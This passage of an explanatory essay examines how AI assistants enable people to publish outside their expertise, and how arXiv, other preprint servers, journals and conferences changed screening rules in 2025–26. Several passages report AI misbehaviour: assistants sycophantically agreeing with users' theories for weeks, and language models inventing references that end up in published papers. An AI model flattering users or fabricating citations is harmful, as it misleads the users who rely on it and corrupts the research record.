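An assistant can stand in for an expert colleague if it really tests the answer, which depends largely on the user. Allan Brooks learned the truth about his theory only from a model that hadn't spent weeks agreeing with him. Because of sycophancy, a user who asks only whether a theory is sound learns very little from a yes. The user should instead start a new conversation, present the claim as someone else's, and ask for the best reasons to think it is wrong. They should also decide in advance how many checks to run and take every objection seriously, even if a later check approves the claim.

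The assistant also has to find its own evidence. The accountant should ask it for studies that did not find her link, and ask which factors specialists usually adjust for. On a fast-moving question, the assistant has to search for recent work, since Claude's answer to Cook was out of date within days.

It also needs a good record on the kind of question at hand. Any good assistant could have explained to Pauling the danger of counting survival from different dates, which is standard material in medical statistics. An assistant's approval is worth most on standard questions like this. Nobody has shown that its approval predicts an expert's on questions that a field is still arguing about or that only insiders know to ask. A trespasser's own theory usually raises such questions, even if its mistakes turn out to be ordinary ones.

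The user must also be able to act on the criticism. If the accountant asks an assistant what might be wrong with her regression, it could list fifteen possible objections, with food security ninth. A nutritional epidemiologist would know which two matter, but the accountant might answer all fifteen with equal care, or pick the ones that are easiest to dismiss. She lacks the kind of knowledge Collins says experts have, which in her case would be knowing which criticisms to ignore.

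If a proof checker or a simple calculation can settle the answer, most of these conditions no longer matter for judging whether it is true. The Lean proof would be valid even if Price had been careless and ChatGPT had flattered him. He would still need someone who knows the subject to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that nobody has proved it before.

When these conditions are only partly met, the user can make only a weaker claim. The shopkeeper shouldn't say that the epidemic will peak in twelve days, but he could say that his assistant found no error in his forecast. That is true, and readers can decide how much weight to give it. An assistant can also make it easier to get an easement from a human expert. An epidemiologist is unlikely to read a stranger's 20-page paper, but might answer an email from the accountant asking whether a study of vitamin D and depression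 needs to adjust for food security.

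## What preprint servers, journals and conferences have changed

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it brought in five new rules, most of them because of AI. A screening rule can test what a paper contains, who its author is, or how many papers the author sends. Only a test of content bears directly on whether a claim is right, but it also takes the most expert time.

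### How arXiv screened papers before

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover. They can decline a submission for lacking originality or significance as well as for being off topic, but they don't send the author comments. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it treats the paper as part of the permanent record. It may withdraw one that broke its policies, but it will consider removing a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

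Authors also needed endorsement before their first submission in a subject. arXiv usually gave this automatically to people from known universities and research institutes, whom it recognised by their email addresses. Others needed an established arXiv author in the subject to vouch for them. An endorser must have posted several papers there between three months and five years ago. Endorsers don't have to read the new paper closely or verify it, but arXiv tells them to refuse anyone who doesn't know the field's basic facts or whose work has no connection to current research.

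That instruction comes close to having endorsers check whether the author is trespassing. It is still a much weaker check than Ballantyne's easements, because an endorser can approve a paper without testing its conclusion. Most academics also never faced it. A university chemist could probably get automatic endorsement to post about epidemics, while a retired epidemiologist with a private email address might have had to ask a stranger for an endorsement.

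arXiv already had a policy on AI as well. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, may not list an AI system as an author, and are fully responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it. There was no general limit on how many papers a person could send.

### Submissions double in two years

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of its newest rule. The monthly total took eight years to double and then two years to double again, so average growth went from about 10% a year to about 40%.

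CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv has been rejecting a larger share of papers, and that the number it holds for closer review has risen even faster. Software or a moderator flags the papers that are held, and arXiv rejects many of them. Papers submitted in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or roughly two for every nine submissions.

AI probably isn't the only cause. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026), and some of that growth must come from more people studying AI. But the field's growth can't easily explain why moderators are rejecting a larger share of submissions.

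arXiv changed its rules five times in response to this growth and to other problems with moderation.

| Start | arXiv's rule | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need prior peer review | Content, as judged by a journal or conference |
| January 2026 | An academic email address no longer earns endorsement by itself | The author's standing in the field |
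| February 2026 | Papers in other languages need a full English version | Language only |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for AI output that the authors didn't check | Content, but only for signs of carelessness |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month and three active at once | Rate of submission |

### Surveys and position papers

A survey, or review article, summarises the research on a topic, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Neither needs an experiment or a proof, so an AI assistant can do nearly all the work. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has taken computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). It normally rejects papers submitted without evidence of this, but doesn't penalise their authors further.

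arXiv's stated reason was that computer science was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Moderators could recognise these, but it took time to separate them from the useful ones. The Decoder reports that arXiv did not regard the rule as new, since surveys and position papers had never officially been among the types of paper it accepts and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. arXiv also said it might do the same in other subjects if they had a similar flood.

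Under the rule, reviewers elsewhere properly check a paper's content, which takes none of the moderators' time. This moves the work more than it reduces it, since a journal that receives a poor survey has to find referees for it, or at least have an editor reject it. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, so someone with a new theory of intelligence can still submit it directly if it is written as a research paper rather than an opinion.

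### Endorsement

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address alone as enough for endorsement. Authors who haven't already posted in a section of the site now need an established arXiv author in their field to vouch for them before they can submit there. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to clamp down on a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

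Mathematicians can still get automatic endorsement with an institutional email address if they have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's instructions for them. This helps doctoral students whose supervisors posted their joint work.

Of the five changes, this one is the most relevant to trespassing, although Wijers spoke of fraud. A university address shows that someone works or studies at a university, but not in which field. The new rule makes an author's standing specific to a field, so a famous physicist posting in quantitative biology for the first time now needs someone there to vouch for her, just as an unknown author would.

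However, arXiv's endorsement fields are broad. All of quantitative biology counts as one, so a geneticist who has posted there before could submit an epidemic forecast without a new endorsement. By Levy's narrow standard of expertise, that would often be trespassing. Endorsement also lasts unless arXiv revokes it, so someone who earned it with a sound first paper could later submit a wild one without further approval from an endorser.

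### English versions

Since February 2026, arXiv has required papers to be in English or to come with a full English translation. Before that, an English abstract was enough. Only about 1% of submissions are not in English, according to a *Nature* report relayed by Slashdot, so this rule affects far fewer people than the others.

Slator, a news site about the translation industry, reports that arXiv presented the change as a way to make research accessible to more readers. It presumably also helps moderators, who need to be able to read a paper to judge it. arXiv accepts faithful machine translations, but Wijers advised authors to check them because, in arXiv's experience, AI translation is "good but not good enough".

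The rule doesn't test the claim, the author or the rate. It could make screening easier or harder. Moderators can now read every submission, but machine translation gives an honest author's paper the same smooth style as one that an assistant wrote from scratch.

### The one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The penalty applies only when the evidence is incontrovertible. His examples, reported by 404 Media, include references to papers that don't exist and remarks that a language model left in the text, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers from the author's experiments.

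The authors lose access to arXiv for a year. After that, Dietterich wrote, a reputable journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later gave CERN Courier a less strict account of the second part, saying that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work. arXiv typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

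Dietterich's reason is that if the authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Sigurðsson gave a more practical reason in a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day. arXiv rejects a good deal of egregious material that the public never sees, and he wanted to stop newcomers and bad actors from submitting repeatedly. Without a penalty, a rejected author loses almost nothing by trying again.

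arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. It usually holds all the co-authors responsible, though only if they agreed to be listed. That isn't always so. Sigurðsson mentions submitters who added an entire scientific collaboration to a paper without telling it. If one member of a team of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and discipline that person, and may also suspend them itself.

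This tests content only narrowly, since it can show that nobody read the reference list but not that an argument is wrong. It could still be effective against careless authors. If each of 30 references independently has a 4% chance of being invented, the lowest rate in *PseudoBench*, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%. The retired accountant can avoid the ban by spending an hour looking up her references, but her paper on vitamin D would be no more reliable.

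The signs of carelessness will also change. An assistant that looks up every reference before citing it, for example, would leave no invented ones to find. Sigurðsson says that arXiv has possible tools, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI systems improve and users adapt. Research integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

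### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two new papers in a calendar month and to have at most three active submissions at once. Rejected papers count towards the total. Revised versions of papers already on the site have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

Boboris explains that before AI, a practical limit existed on how fast anyone could write papers independently, and moderators stepped in when someone far exceeded it. It is no longer clear where that limit lies. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its own tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI. Dietterich, by then chair of the editorial advisory council, told Gault in a statement that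 a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

Unlike the ban, the cap requires no judgment about quality. It limits how many papers a person can submit, now that papers take little effort to write. Someone with ten papers ready has to choose the best two, because even a rejected paper counts toward the limit of two a month. The cap gives someone with only one paper no such reason to hold back.

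arXiv counts the person who submits a paper and not everyone listed on it. The cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors do the submitting. A small group could do the same, though each of its members would need endorsement.

arXiv's author cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. The server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer and usually busier than September, so the total might have been higher still without the cap, but one month of data is too little to tell.

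The cap's effect was also bound to be limited. If everyone kept to two papers, October's submissions came from at least 21,076 accounts. With that many people submitting, restricting the most prolific ones can relieve moderators of the worst repeat submitters, but it can't return arXiv to its 2024 volume. The time an ordinary paper now waits would be a more useful measure of success than the number of submissions.

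### Other preprint servers

SSRN is a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier and best known for social science. On 1 December 2025 it stopped accepting papers in languages other than English, even those with an English title and abstract. On its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, SSRN attributes the change to a sustained rise in submissions and problems with research integrity, and says it can no longer spare the resources for such papers. arXiv's language rule is meant to ensure that moderators and readers can understand papers, whereas SSRN's is openly meant to reduce its workload. SSRN's rule excludes sound and unsound papers alike. Authors can presumably resubmit with a machine translation, which would give SSRN more AI-written text to screen.

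In November 2025 SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, paused new submissions about AI, including tests of AI models, proposals for new ones and theories about AI's future. Its moderators still accepted some empirical social research on AI, case by case. The director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause lasted about three months. It was meant to take pressure off the moderators, encourage authors to post such work elsewhere, and give SocArXiv time to write an AI policy, which it published in March 2026.

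SocArXiv had some reason for its temporary topic ban, though such a ban sounds crude. A person who has spent weeks talking to an assistant may well come away with a theory about assistants, and a moderator trained in sociology can't easily judge a claim about how a language model works. The pause let SocArXiv turn away papers that its moderators lacked the expertise to assess, but it also shut out computer scientists who knew the subject.

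bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, rely more on checks of content. Staff and volunteer scientists look for plagiarism, for material that isn't science, and for claims that could endanger people's health. bioRxiv has long declined review articles, so arXiv's rule of October 2025 moved computer science closer to what biologists were used to. medRxiv also requires authors to state their funding, competing interests and ethical approval, and to give a registration number for any clinical trial. These requirements would have slowed Cameron and Pauling a little. They are much less of an obstacle to the accountant, because a study of anonymous public survey data needs no new patients and usually no new ethical approval.

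In the summer of 2025, moderators at PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint server, took down a manuscript about generative AI interfaces appearing in the author's dreams, then took down a second version the author posted soon afterwards. Checking papers after posting lets good work appear at once, but it relies on someone noticing bad work and complaining.

viXra, the archive of alternative theories from which Collins and colleagues took their papers, has split its collection. The main site asks for papers written without AI, and authors who used an assistant are supposed to post on a separate site, ai.viXra.org. This sorts papers by how people wrote them, and neither site tests whether they are right. It also relies on authors to be honest, and an author who wants a serious reading has a reason not to be.

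### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

Journals can measure one kind of carelessness, since anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a research letter in the *Lancet*, describes an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts, and contained about 125.6 million references.

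The audit covered the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the US index of biomedical research assigns to each paper. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record with the title and other details that the citing paper gave. References that didn't match went through further filters. Some filters removed mismatches caused by the software misreading the text. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then separated likely inventions from sloppy citations. One sloppy citation, to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", matched a real article on people with intellectual disabilities that had a much longer title.

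Topaz and colleagues searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it. If the paper existed but the identifier was wrong, they recorded an ordinary error.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
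| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose a little more, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The twelvefold increase reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) comes from these reference counts.

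To test the method, three people independently checked 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them. Their agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found that 91% of the references the software called fabricated were fabricated. If that rate holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 3,700 are fabricated, which hardly changes the trend.

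One in 277 is better read as a minimum, because the test did not measure how many fabrications the software missed, and it could have missed many. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit left out the 23% of references with no identifier. Most of those were to things like books and websites, but an invented article could easily be among them.

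The audit also could not establish the cause of the fake references. Topaz and colleagues give paper mills, deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes, according to Practical Neurology. The steepest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, which suggests that AI played a large part. Review articles had the highest rate of fake references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

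Even the 2026 rate of fabrication is tiny, given that most biomedical papers now show signs of AI-assisted writing. Most people who write with AI evidently check their references, use tools that don't invent them, or include invented references that the audit couldn't detect. Counting fabrications is therefore a poor way to find AI-assisted papers, and an even worse way to find people writing outside their expertise. But the fabrications do show that referees and editors often don't look references up. Topaz and colleagues want journals to verify references automatically at submission, screen already published papers, and record the results alongside each article. Software could do most of this without taking up referees' time.

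### What journals ask for

Journals mostly experience the problem as a growing number of submissions, as *Organization Science* did. Some have responded with rules for the kinds of paper that AI makes easiest to produce.

Several journals from the publisher Frontiers test a paper's content, and their condition is harder to meet than the *Journal of Global Health*'s request for written explanations. They won't consider a paper that only analyses a public genetic database unless the authors confirm the result in a group of patients or in the laboratory. An AI assistant can't supply patients, so the condition restores some of the work that AI removed. It also makes false results less likely to be published, because a link that appears by chance in one dataset usually won't appear in another. However, an honest researcher without a laboratory can't meet the condition.

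In 2023 *Nature* and many other journals decided that an AI system can't be an author, since it can't take responsibility for the work, and that authors must report how they used one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted a similar policy that year. These disclosure rules don't require anyone to check whether a claim is correct or whether the author has the expertise to make it. A disclosure could help a referee decide what to check, for example if an author reports that an AI assistant chose the statistical model. If the author says only that AI improved the language, the referee learns very little, and editors can't reliably find out whether it did more.

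### What conferences punish

Computer science conferences have the same problem and less time to deal with it, because thousands of papers arrive by a single deadline. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models. Its organisers said they would reject papers without review if the authors hid extensive use, or if the papers contained invented references.

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, found out about invented references in its papers after its 2025 meeting. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned, or about 1%. All of the papers had passed peer review. The organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

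Dietterich drew the opposite conclusion for arXiv, where one invented reference can lead moderators to distrust everything else in the paper. The difference makes some sense, because NeurIPS referees had already read these papers and judged the research, which gave them better evidence of quality than the reference list. An arXiv moderator has only a few minutes, and a reference that doesn't exist may be the clearest evidence available.

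Other conferences limit how many papers a person can submit. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows each person to be an author on at most 25 submissions. The limit applies to every author of a paper, so a team can't avoid it by taking turns to submit, as it could on arXiv. But the limit is so high that it affects hardly anyone except the heads of very large laboratories.

IJCAI, a general AI conference, introduced a submission fee for 2026. Each paper costs $100 to submit unless none of its authors is on another submission, so a retired engineer who sends in his only paper would pay nothing. The conference can charge the fee without judging the paper. People who send weak papers pay the most per acceptance. An author whose papers have a 50% chance of acceptance pays $200 on average for each success, while one whose papers have a 2% chance pays $5,000.

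## Who sends the extra papers, and whom the new rules stop

Endorsement keeps out people who are new to a field, while a cap on submissions limits people who submit many papers. Which rule does more good depends on who sends the extra papers. They may come from people writing outside their expertise, from specialists who now publish far more in their own field than they used to, or from people who mainly want a longer list of publications. These groups overlap. For example, a doctor who wants a promotion may write about subjects she doesn't know.

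### More authors or busier ones

Thomas Dietterich blames a fairly small share of arXiv's authors for many of its low-quality submissions. In mathematics, where submissions have grown especially fast, public records suggest that most of the growth comes from a much larger group. Contaldi (2026) compared September 2025 with September 2026, leaving out papers that authors had also listed under computer science. Papers more than doubled, from 3,945 to 8,203, while 13,536 different people were authors, compared with 8,267 a year earlier. The average author was on 1.27 papers, up from 1.11, and the average paper had 2.09 authors, down from 2.33. These quantities are related by

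papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so Contaldi could divide the growth into parts. More authors account for 67% of it, more papers per author for 18%, and smaller teams for 15%.

But a monthly count of authors can rise just because existing authors post more often. Suppose 1,200 mathematicians each post a paper every four months, so that about 300 of them appear in any one month. If AI lets them post every two months, about 600 will appear each month, even though nobody new has joined.

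A longer period reduces this problem. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared January to August 2026 with the same months of 2025. The number of mathematics papers rose by 34% and the number of authors by 17%. By Contaldi's method, the increase in authors would account for a little over half of the growth in papers. The two periods differ, and growth was much faster in September, so the share could be higher or lower now.

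Nee and colleagues also found an increase in very productive authors. The number with at least five papers in eight months rose from 1,234 to 2,241, and the number with at least ten rose from 107 to 289. Some of these "authors" may be several people who share a name. Of the 2,241, only 267 had posted no mathematics in the same months of the previous two years, so most were not newcomers.

The cap would affect few of them, because two papers a month still allows 16 in eight months, and only 0.5% of the authors were on ten or more. Contaldi calculated that it could have held back at most 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026, the share with at least one author on three or more papers that month.

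Dietterich could still be right. Public records include only papers that arXiv posted. Moderators also see the ones they reject, and a few authors may be responsible for many of those. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that prolific authors say they can explain their output. arXiv could settle much of this by publishing the number of rejected papers per submitter.

Other fields have grown differently. In computer science, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes most of the growth from 2022 to 2025 to a rising number of authors, and much of that must reflect the popularity of AI as a subject. An economist who blogs as paulgp found no surge of papers in economics, where the number on arXiv grew by 14% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 19% a year from 2024 to 2026. Contaldi found economics and finance 17% above their earlier trend since December 2025, but growth there had gradually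 begun to speed up around the end of 2024.

### Working without a colleague

Contaldi's figures on single-author papers are more relevant to trespassing. The number of such papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026. It rose by 44% in quantitative biology, even though the total number of papers in that field fell slightly. In experimental particle physics, where papers usually report measurements by large teams, the share of single-author papers did not rise.

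This is roughly what one would expect if people now use an assistant for work that once required a colleague. A co-author is often the only person who tests a claim before it reaches a moderator, so fewer co-authors could mean fewer of Ballantyne's easements. But the records don't show anyone's training or use of AI. An established number theorist who no longer needs a student's help would be counted as another single author.

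Contaldi's own paper is an example of the change. He works in a physics department, and the paper is a statistical study of publishing. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, analyzed it and wrote the first draft in under four hours, while he set the questions and reviewed the results. He estimates that the usual methods would have taken at least a week. Readers can use his counts to check the split between authors, output and team size, but they have to take more of his trend analysis on trust.

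### Letters on 58 topics

The clearest evidence of people writing across many fields comes from letters to medical journals. Two days after Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd published a malaria study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an editor showed them a letter that raised "robust objections" and cited some of their own earlier papers for claims those papers did not support. According to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025), the letter's last author was a physician who had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, in journals covering 58 topics.

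Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, then examined more than 730,000 letters from 2005 to September 2025. They found nearly 8,000 people who had moved from the bottom 5% of letter writers before 2023 to the top 5% in 2023–2025. This group made up 3% of active letter writers but contributed 22% of the letters, almost 23,000.

Those totals average about three letters per person over three years, if no two members of the group shared a letter. The physician with more than 80 was an extreme case. Most people write very few letters, so a handful is enough to reach the top 5%.

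Chaccour and colleagues ran AI detection on 81 of the physician's letters, not on the whole collection. The 81 letters scored an average of 80 on a 100-point scale of likely AI use, and the physician had declared AI use in 13 of them. Letters that another prolific writer had published in the late 2000s scored zero.

Covering 58 medical topics suggests trespassing on a large scale, since nobody is likely to be an expert on all of them, but it doesn't prove it. A statistician could write to journals in dozens of specialities and discuss only study design, which would keep her within one field by Ballantyne's definition. Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, recommends that editors flag anyone who publishes more than ten letters in their first year of writing them and whose letters outnumber their original studies by more than five to one. He warns that such flags will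 catch legitimate statisticians and trainees, and wants an editor to read the letter before deciding.

Pandey thinks the motive is plain, because indexes count each published letter as a citable work that can help with promotion or funding. He reports that one journal, *Neurosurgical Review*, retracted 129 letters and commentaries that it suspected people had mass-produced with undeclared AI. If the writers don't care whether their criticisms are true, they resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter more than Pauling. By Satta's reasoning they also trespass, because they assert things beyond their competence. Whether a writer is indifferent or sincere matters to an editor mainly when choosing a deterrent. If letters no longer counted, people who want a longer list of publications might stop sending them, but the change wouldn't deter someone who sincerely believes the malaria study is wrong.

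Evidence of the same behaviour in physics is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, who skims every new paper in a small area of particle physics, described the first one they judged to be obviously AI-generated, from late 2024. It combined standard equations from different parts of physics without connecting them, and its authors had produced four such papers in a month, all in different fields. By the end of 2025, the commenter reported seeing about one a week.

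### Specialists who publish too much

Insiders can overload reviewers too. *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) appeared in late August, so its count averages nearly one paper a day. *Prolific authors and why they’re a problem* (2026) cites a computer science index in which five people had more than 365 papers in a year and 361 had more than 100.

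These counts don't show whether the papers are bad or whether AI wrote them. A member of a large team can be named on many papers that others mostly wrote. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) reports that the analytics company Clarivate left 432 authors off its list of highly cited researchers because of their extreme publication rates. It also asks whether the concern about such authors is exaggerated.

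These studies cannot show how many of the extra papers come from trespassers. A first-time author in arXiv's mathematics section could be a doctoral student, a physicist trying a new subject, or a retired engineer, and an established author could be an algebraist writing about statistics. Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper's references had moved from those in its authors' earlier work. Applying their method to the 2026 papers could show whether established authors have begun to stray further. It would reveal little about people with no earlier papers, and experts would still have to judge whether the work was sound.

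### Screening by content, standing or rate

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-offs. Suppose outsiders, meaning people with no record in the field, send 1,000 papers and insiders send 9,000. If 5% of the outsiders' papers and 60% of the insiders' are sound, outsiders send 50 sound papers and insiders send 5,400. Of the 4,550 unsound papers, 3,600 come from insiders.

A vouching rule stops 80% of outsiders' papers, whatever their quality, and lets all the insiders' papers through. A cap of two papers a month affects 300 insiders who each wrote five, and only 30% of those papers are sound. The cap holds back 900 of them, which the insiders choose at random. An expert check catches half of unsound papers but also rejects 4% of sound ones.

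| | Vouching | Cap | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound papers stopped, of 4,550 | 760 (17%) | 630 (14%) | 2,275 (50%) |
| Outsiders' sound papers stopped, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Insiders' sound papers stopped, of 5,400 | 0 | 270 (5%) | 216 (4%) |

Vouching stops 19 unsound papers for every sound one it loses, a better ratio than the other two rules. But it lets through 83% of the unsound papers, mostly because insiders wrote them, and the sound papers it loses are all by outsiders. The expert check removes far more unsound papers and treats everyone alike, but specialists have to read all 10,000 papers, which would take 10,000 hours at an hour each. The cap takes almost no time to run. It would also lose fewer sound papers if authors could tell which of their papers were best, but it might only delay some of the unsound ones until the next month.

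The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If outsiders sent half of the 10,000 papers, the same vouching rule would stop 56% of the unsound ones. If AI assistants raised the share of outsiders' papers that are sound from 5% to 40%, the rule would stop 320 sound papers along with 480 unsound ones. Vouching therefore makes most sense when outsiders send many papers and few of those are sound, but nobody has measured how many they send or what share is sound since the surge began.

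Real rules are also less tidy than these. For example, arXiv's endorsement fields are so broad that many trespassers would count as insiders. And "sound" papers range from those that are correct but trivial to those that change the field.

### Objections to the new rules

In a blog post that Claude helped her organise, Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's cap ties how much science people can share to how much time volunteer moderators have. She thinks a researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may honestly produce results faster than before, and that arXiv is asking such people to slow down so that it can keep working the old way. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, she writes, the remedy should apply only to them.

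She also thinks the cap affects the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count towards the limit, authors may hold back anything a moderator might reject, including small or unfinished results that other scientists could use. But a paper mill can avoid the cap by rotating its submitters, as large collaborations can.

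The laboratory's problem seems minor, because a co-author can submit the third paper. A student posting five chapters alone would need three months, which is a bigger burden but still not a severe one. Avasthi's objection about incentives is harder to answer, because the cap discourages a cautious author with an unusual idea as well as someone with ten weak papers. She is also right that arXiv has not said what would lead it to lift the limit.

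arXiv's reply is about fairness to other authors. Moderators' time is scarce whether or not there is a cap, and without one, a person who sends ten papers uses five times as much of it as a person who sends two. In the statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich calls this unfair to authors of good papers, who have to wait. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. Fairness is a good reason for a temporary limit, but it becomes less convincing the longer arXiv's new tools take.

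The one-year ban has a different weakness, in that it could be hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers a year on arXiv may contain invented references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to fear the penalty. If arXiv caught one careless paper in 50, someone who sent ten such papers would have about an 18% chance of a ban. Others think a year is too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, authors can appeal, and research has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

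Nee and colleagues accept that endorsement can reduce abuse, but say it raises barriers for independent scholars, people at poorly connected institutions, and researchers entering a new field. They want preprint servers to measure how often they wrongly reject papers as well as how often they wrongly accept them. Wrongful rejections are hard to measure under endorsement because most of the papers it stops never reach a moderator. arXiv could send its moderators a random sample of unendorsed papers and compare their quality with that of other submissions.

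### Submission fees

A submission fee discourages weak papers without anyone having to judge them. In the earlier model, where a publication was worth 100 hours and a paper took 2, a paper was worth submitting if its chance of acceptance was above 2%. If the author's time is worth $25 an hour, a $100 fee adds the equivalent of 4 hours and raises that threshold to 6%.

The available evidence on submission fees comes from economics. According to paulgp, the American Economic Association charged members $100 and non-members $200 to submit a paper in 2015, and raised the fees to $200 and $300 around 2019 or 2020. Submissions to its main journal fell, and in 2025 they were still below their 2018 peak. But the pandemic came at the same time, and submissions to two of the association's other journals have grown strongly, so this is only weak evidence that fees reduce submissions.

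A paper mill can pass a $100 fee on to its customers, and a well-funded laboratory can easily afford it. The fee would be harder on an independent researcher or someone at a poor university, even if their work is sound. It would also do little to deter an amateur who has spent 300 hours on a theory and is certain it is right. Waivers could help researchers without money, but someone would have to decide who deserves one.

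### AI screening

Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to handle the papers that AI helps produce. Software could check whether a paper's methods support its claims and whether its statistics match the data. She reports no trial of such a system. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist* accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, a discouraging result for such broad screening, although newer models may do better. Narrow tasks are more promising. An audit of references by Topaz and colleagues shows that software can check on a very large scale whether cited papers exist.

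Most authors now use AI assistants, so screening for AI text would not separate good papers from bad ones. Relying on authors' honesty doesn't work well either. Medical Dialogues describes a letter to the journal *PRiMER* whose authors declared that they had used no AI, but AI-detection tools flagged it. Nee and colleagues cite a study of 5,114 journals in which AI-written text increased at similar rates whether or not the journal had an AI policy.

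*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* uses a detector only to decide whom to question. It received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and the detector flagged 21. Its editors now ask anyone whose letter is flagged to quote a verifiable passage from each source that backs up their claim, according to *Science*. This is easy for someone who has read the sources. It might have stopped the letter about malaria, since the papers it cited didn't support its claims. But an assistant with access to the papers can find quotations too, and could pick misleading ones.

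Another problem with any automatic screen is that authors who can run it themselves can revise a paper until it passes, just as Price and Barreto had ChatGPT check their proofs until it found no errors. The revisions may improve the paper, or the author may only learn how to satisfy the screen.

### Data, records of the work, and proofs

Avasthi proposes faster moderation for papers with an inspectable record of the work, including raw data, code and what AI tools did. Nee and colleagues expect papers to become packages of claims, code, checks and, where suitable, formal proofs. They also suggest more checks for new or unusually prolific submitters, which would combine screening by standing with screening by submission rate. Neither proposal comes with trial results.

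An honest author who works with an agent can attach such a record with almost no effort, and fabricating a consistent one is harder. Such records would therefore help against paper mills that invent their results, but they show only that somebody did the work. Even if the retired accountant supplied her survey data, code and a full transcript of her conversations with the assistant, her analysis would still leave out food security.

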